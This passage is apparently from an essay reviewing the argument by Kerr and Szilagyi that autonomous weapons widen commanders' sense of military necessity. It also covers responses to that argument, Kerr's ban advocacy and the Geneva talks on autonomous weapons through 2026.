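Wood imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with soldiers and five to ten civilians inside, whose destruction would justify up to twenty civilian deaths. A precision bomb would kill everyone in the building. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and probably three to five civilians, because it sometimes misidentifies a mop as a rifle or a telephone receiver as a pistol. Wood concludes that the commander must use the drone, because the duty of precaution requires the less harmful means, so having the drone makes it illegal to use the bomb.

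Critics might answer that the drone, unlike the bomb, picks out the cleaner and shoots him. Wood replies that with either weapon, the commander directs the attack at the command centre and expects civilian deaths but does not intend them. The argument is uncomfortable, but anyone who rejects it has to explain why the cleaner would be better off if the army bombed the building.

This is probably the best evidence against a looser test, because an army with precise weapons has to meet a higher standard of care than one without them. But that standard applies to how the army attacks a given target and doesn't require it to attack fewer targets. Suppose the command centre in Wood's example were a minor one, whose destruction would justify only five deaths. With up to ten civilians inside, the bomb could be disproportionate, in which case the army would have to leave the building alone. The drone,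 with at most five expected deaths, would make the attack lawful, so the civilians would be in more danger than if the army had only the bomb.

Wood also lets perceived need affect how much risk is acceptable, a pattern Kerr and Szilagyi would recognise. He writes that commanders may be permitted to use even highly limited systems, despite the risks, when tactical failure could lead to operational or strategic calamity. That is reasonable where the danger is real, but it also lets commanders who exaggerate a mission's importance persuade themselves to accept more risk to civilians.

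### Eighty targets an hour

Heller (2023) is more optimistic than Wood. In *The Concept of “the Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that bias, fear, anger and fatigue distort soldiers' decisions so badly that autonomous weapons will eventually comply with IHL better than humans ever have.

In a 2025 reply in the same journal, Elke Schwarz and Neil Renic objected that Heller was comparing real humans with imaginary machines. Their main example is Project Maven, an American programme that searches large amounts of data and nominates targets. A human still approves each one, but Schwarz and Renic describe this as a mechanized task in which officers can authorise "as many as 80 targets in an hour of work", an average of 45 seconds per decision. They conclude that the designers put speed and volume first.

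Humans approve Maven's targets, so the programme bears on Kerr and Szilagyi's argument only by analogy. It shows that software can remove a limit on how many attacks an army can prepare, which is the kind of change that the second row of the table requires. It is unclear from the figure of 80 approvals how many strikes followed, how many civilians the officers expected to die, or whether they would have rejected some targets if they had worked more slowly. So the figure isn't direct evidence that the proportionality test has loosened. But officers who spend 45 seconds on each target have little time to weigh it afresh, and would probably have to rely on limits set beforehand.

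### Whether robots make wars easier to start

In his editorial, Kerr also predicted that states able to send robots instead of soldiers would go to war more readily, and so more often. This claim falls under the *jus ad bellum*, the law on whether a state may resort to force, which has its own proportionality test. The claim about proportionality falls under IHL, which applies once a conflict has begun. Roff (2015), in *Lethal Autonomous Weapons and Jus ad Bellum Proportionality*, argues that a state's plans to use autonomous weapons also bear on the earlier decision to resort to force, which most of the debate has neglected.

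Either of Kerr's claims could be true without the other. Robots might lead to more wars in which armies fought as they do now, or to the same number of wars with many more attacks in each. If both claims are true, the effects multiply.

Heller calls the claim that autonomous weapons would make it easier to go to war the most persuasive objection to them, and thinks critics understate it. Critics usually say that democracies will fight more readily if fewer of their own soldiers die. Heller adds that governments also hesitate to kill foreign civilians, so a weapon that spared civilians would remove another reason for restraint. The objection therefore gets stronger as the weapons comply better with IHL.

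He nevertheless sees it as an objection to modern warfare, not to autonomous weapons in particular, because most weapons developed over the past century have made war easier in the same way. This answers the claim that the problem is new, but Kerr could still be right that robots will lead to more wars. If earlier weapons lowered the threshold for war, that is some reason to expect the next one to lower it further.

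## What the authors proposed and how others responded

If autonomous weapons widen what seems necessary even when they comply with the law, a government can't solve the problem by making sure they comply. Kerr and Szilagyi's joint work contains little about what to do instead. The article's abstracts propose no remedy. In the chapter's abstract, they call adoption avoidable and ask readers to "consider the full and real consequences" of a future with these weapons. In an abstract of the chapter, they also write that IHL is not the only way to regulate the weapons and may not be the best. That leaves room for an arms-control treaty or human rights law, but they don't choose between them. Kerr made the detailed proposals, alone or with others, and Szilagyi may not have agreed with all of them.

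### Kerr's requests to Canada

In his editorial, Kerr asked the Canadian government to do four things "at a minimum":

- impose a national moratorium on the use of killer robots;
- commit itself to IHL and international human rights law in everything to do with robot weapons, and strengthen that law if necessary;
- be as open as possible about its internal weapons reviews, including the measures it uses to test robots;
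- take part in the international debate and exchange best practices with other states.

Kerr's archived website gives two dates for the editorial. The post is dated 27 April 2014, but a note above the text gives 26 April 2016 as the date it first appeared in the *Ottawa Citizen*. The year 2016 must be a mistake, because Kerr wrote that Canadians would launch their campaign on "Monday", and a notice from the University of Ottawa (2014) lists a public event at Ottawa's City Hall on Monday, 28 April 2014. The notice and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots' *Outreach in Ottawa, Canada* (2014) both date the editorial to 27 April 2014.

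Of the four requests, the moratorium best fits the argument about necessity. If people's sense of what is necessary expands once armed forces adopt the weapons, a country can prevent this by not using them. But Kerr's moratorium covered only use, while the campaign he supported also wanted to ban development and production. Canada could have observed the moratorium and still built the weapons, and Bode and Huelss think that norms start to form at that stage.

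A promise to obey IHL does nothing about a broadening of what commanders think is militarily necessary. Strengthening IHL might help, but Kerr didn't explain how. Open legal reviews of weapons would let outsiders see how reliably a robot identifies its targets, but they probably wouldn't reveal a change in commanders' views of necessity, since such reviews generally leave out proportionality.

Canada was not ready to go even that far. In November 2013 its representative in Geneva had called the weapons "an emerging issue" that needed more discussion and thought.

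In July 2015 Kerr argued for a full ban in *A ban on killer robots is the ethical choice* (Kerr 2015). He explained why he had signed an open letter in which AI and robotics researchers called for a ban on offensive autonomous weapons. He mentioned the danger of an arms race, but his main reasons were moral. He repeated his editorial's point about a moral line and added that good results alone can never justify "playing Russian roulette with the lives of others". He left military necessity out of his summary of the piece.

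### The 2017 letter to Trudeau

On 2 November 2017, Kerr and four AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, Rich Sutton and Doina Precup, wrote to Justin Trudeau, then Canada's prime minister. Their letter, *Call for an International Ban on the Weaponization of Artificial Intelligence*, urged Canada to become the 20th country to support a ban, to announce its support at the UN talks later that month, and to work with other states on a new agreement. The ban would cover weapons that remove "meaningful human control" from choosing targets and using lethal force. They reminded Trudeau that Canada had initiated the treaty against landmines. According to the campaign group Mines Action Canada, more than 200 AI researchers in Canada signed the letter, and the number of signatories later passed 650.

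The words "necessity" and "proportionality" do not appear in the letter. Its closest link to Kerr and Szilagyi's argument is a warning that autonomous weapons would let armies fight "at a scale greater than ever", which concerns the number of attacks and not the test for each one. In the press material, Sutton said that AI technology "is not inherently either good or bad", which sounds much like the technological neutrality that Kerr and Szilagyi reject. The letter probably attracted more signatures because Kerr kept his theory out of it, as people can support the same ban for different reasons.

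Australian researchers released a similar letter at the same time. One of them, Toby Walsh, wrote in The Conversation's *Dear Prime Minister, we'd like you to join the call* that "stupid AI" worried him most, because current machines could not make life-or-death decisions correctly. Once the weapons improved, he expected to worry about how they would destabilise relations between states. Kerr also objected to weapons that worked, but on legal grounds.

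Kerr explained why he wanted a treaty in a 2017 interview with The Fulcrum, the University of Ottawa's student newspaper, published as *U of O prof, research team call for a federal ban*. He said IHL already applied to every technology, but no treaty dealt specifically with handing the decision to kill to a machine. The United States required appropriate human judgment in such decisions, but this was only a policy, and Kerr thought it a lower standard than meaningful human control.

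The interviewer asked whether a ban would leave Canada vulnerable if Russia, China and the United States went ahead anyway. Kerr compared a ban to the law against murder, which nobody considers a failure just because people commit murder every day. In his view, a ban "sets a normative threshold" and gives other states grounds for sanctions against anyone who crosses it.

This is a fair answer to the complaint that some states would break a ban, but it doesn't deal with Canada's vulnerability. A state that never joined the treaty could use robots without breaking it, and those robots would be just as effective. Kerr and Szilagyi's own reasoning makes the difficulty worse, because a state whose enemy had robots would presumably come to see its own as necessary too. Kerr's idea of a threshold still suits the problem they described. If a technology can shift people's sense of what is acceptable,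 a treaty with a fixed standard might slow that shift, at least among the states that sign it.

### Sousa e Silva's review and Asaro's alternative

Sousa e Silva (2016), in *Book review*, assessed *Robot Law* for the law journal *SCRIPTed* and gave Kerr and Szilagyi's chapter two sentences. He wrote that they see a pressing need for an international agreement but "do not have a strong opinion" on how to tackle the problems. This fits their abstracts. He did not mention their claim about necessity. He introduced the book's part on war by saying that the advantages of robots lead to the "inevitability" of killer robots, an assumption the chapter argues against.

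Sousa e Silva contrasted the chapter with the next one, by Peter Asaro of the New School in New York. The two chapters came from the same side of the debate. Asaro and Kerr both belonged to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and spoke at the campaign's events in Ottawa in 2014. But Asaro made a definite proposal for laws that would prohibit autonomous weapons in advance, and based his case on customary law and the Martens Clause.

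If no treaty mentions a practice, a government might conclude that it is allowed. The Russian diplomat Friedrich Fromhold von Martens proposed the clause to prevent this, for the preamble to the 1899 Hague Convention on land warfare. In cases the written rules don't cover, it kept people under the protection of principles that come from the usages of civilised nations, "the laws of humanity and the requirements of the public conscience". Sousa e Silva notes that lawyers have interpreted the clause as a general reference to morality or natural law, and that they still dispute its exact meaning. According to Sousa e Silva, Asaro concluded that humanitarian law opposes any use of robots in war without meaningful human control.

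The clause looks like a good check on a growing sense of necessity, because humanity and conscience don't obviously depend on what an army is able to do. A new drone makes more strikes possible without giving anyone a new reason to think a machine should decide whom to kill. But the public conscience could also shift if people got used to autonomous weapons, as some governments seem to have got used to automated air defence, and a court might then find that the public no longer objected. Asaro's proposal partly guards against this, because a prohibition that states write down early doesn't depend on later opinion in the same way.

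*Handle With Care* (2023), a paper from Harvard's Kennedy School, also rejects compliance with the laws of war as an adequate test for killer robots, though nothing indicates that it is a reply to Kerr and Szilagyi. It argues that there are good reasons for the law to let human combatants harm innocent people in some cases, but that these reasons do not extend to robots, so the weapons should be judged by the demands of individual human rights. This objection is more radical than Kerr and Szilagyi's worry that robots will stretch a permission to cause harm, because it holds that robots should never have had that permission.

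### Thin engagement with the necessity argument

Scholars seem to have paid little attention to the claim that robots multiply military necessity, although they may have discussed it in books and articles that are hard to find. In an early report on the Miami panel in *The Next Drones*, Iacovelli (2012) repeated Kerr and Szilagyi's point that robotic warfare had moved quickly from computer games to real battlefields. Iacovelli, who worked with databases and was not a lawyer, named proportionality and discrimination, but not necessity, as the key legal tests for drones.

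Other sources list the work without discussing it. The LAWS & War Crimes Project's *Bibliography* (2019), from the Graduate Institute in Geneva, includes the article among 55 works on regulation and doesn't comment on any of them. SSRN, a research archive, records 322 downloads of the chapter and 160 of the article. Those numbers are low, but many readers would have used the publishers' versions.

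Where Kerr and Szilagyi published may explain some of this. Many of the works in the Geneva list appeared in journals of international law or national security law, where military lawyers such as Schmitt debate the subject. Kerr and Szilagyi published in a humanities journal and in a book that also covers sex robots and traffic law.

The closest parallel comes from Jody Williams, who won the Nobel Peace Prize for her work against landmines and helped to found the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots. In VICE's *The Inevitabilities of Killer Robots*, an essay probably from 2015, she rejected the idea that the weapons are inevitable. She wrote that if they reached the battlefield, the inevitable result would be "the creation of military necessity where none yet exists". No army had fielded such weapons, so she thought no army could claim to need them. In her view, the real "need" was continued military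 dominance, and defence contracts worth billions of dollars kept the research going.

Williams was writing about the need to have the weapons, while Kerr and Szilagyi were mainly concerned with the need to use force. A government could buy robots only to keep up with a rival, without coming to see more targets as worth attacking. Williams's essay doesn't name Kerr or Szilagyi. She could have heard their argument, because directors of the Nobel Women's Initiative, which she helped to found, took part in the 2014 events in Ottawa where Kerr spoke. But Krishnan had expressed a similar fear before any of them, so the similarity isn't evidence that Kerr and Szilagyi influenced her.

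### Szilagyi's later work

Szilagyi has apparently not developed the necessity argument further. The University of Manitoba lists autonomous weapons among the subjects she has published on, but says her current projects concern the ethics of social robots and legal advice for farmers who use digital technology. Her 2022 thesis, *Artificial Intelligence & the Machine-ation of the Rule of Law*, examines sentencing software, facial recognition and language processing. In *The Rule of Law After Artificial Intelligence*, a book on the use of AI in legal work, she asks whether law would still achieve its aims if machines took over its decisions.

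One idea does carry over from the work with Kerr: a technology can change the law that people expect to govern it. But the process is different. Sentencing software can take a decision away from a judge, while in the argument about necessity, commanders and lawyers still make the judgment, but the weapon has changed what they think is reasonable.

### The Geneva talks

The UN talks that Kerr wanted Canada to influence take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which states banned blinding lasers. States held their first expert meeting on autonomous weapons in May 2014, a few weeks after his editorial. The experts' most recent session ran from 31 August to 4 September 2026, and the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots reported on it under the heading "Nothing less than negotiations".

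As The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (November 2026), governments meeting in Geneva agreed on 21 November 2026 to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons. Experts have two years to draft the text, and governments left open whether it will be legally binding. According to the same report, the United States had proposed a five-year path to a nonbinding agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules. So states have gone further than Canada was willing to go in 2013, but they haven't committed to the ban Kerr asked for in 2017.

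If the rules only required the weapons to comply with IHL, they would not address Kerr and Szilagyi's concern. A requirement of meaningful human control would do more, because an army could then attack only as fast as people could make real decisions. Its effect would depend heavily on how "meaningful" was defined, since the officers in the Maven programme approved up to 80 targets in an hour. Restrictions on how long a weapon may operate, over what area and against how many targets would limit the number of attacks more directly. None of these rules would stop commanders from gradually accepting more civilian deaths for the same kind of target. To prevent that, states would need to record the harm their commanders expected and accepted, and compare the records over the years.

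The timing is also awkward for an argument about what happens "once the technology is adopted", because adoption has begun. In *AI, Drones, and the War in Iran*, a Council on Foreign Relations panel from mid-2026, the journalist Missy Ryan said the US military was using some of its new autonomous weapons in the war it had begun in February. In 2015, when no army had fielded such weapons, Williams could argue that no army needed them. The experts in Geneva will draft rules for weapons that some armies already use, and those armies will have a say in the text.
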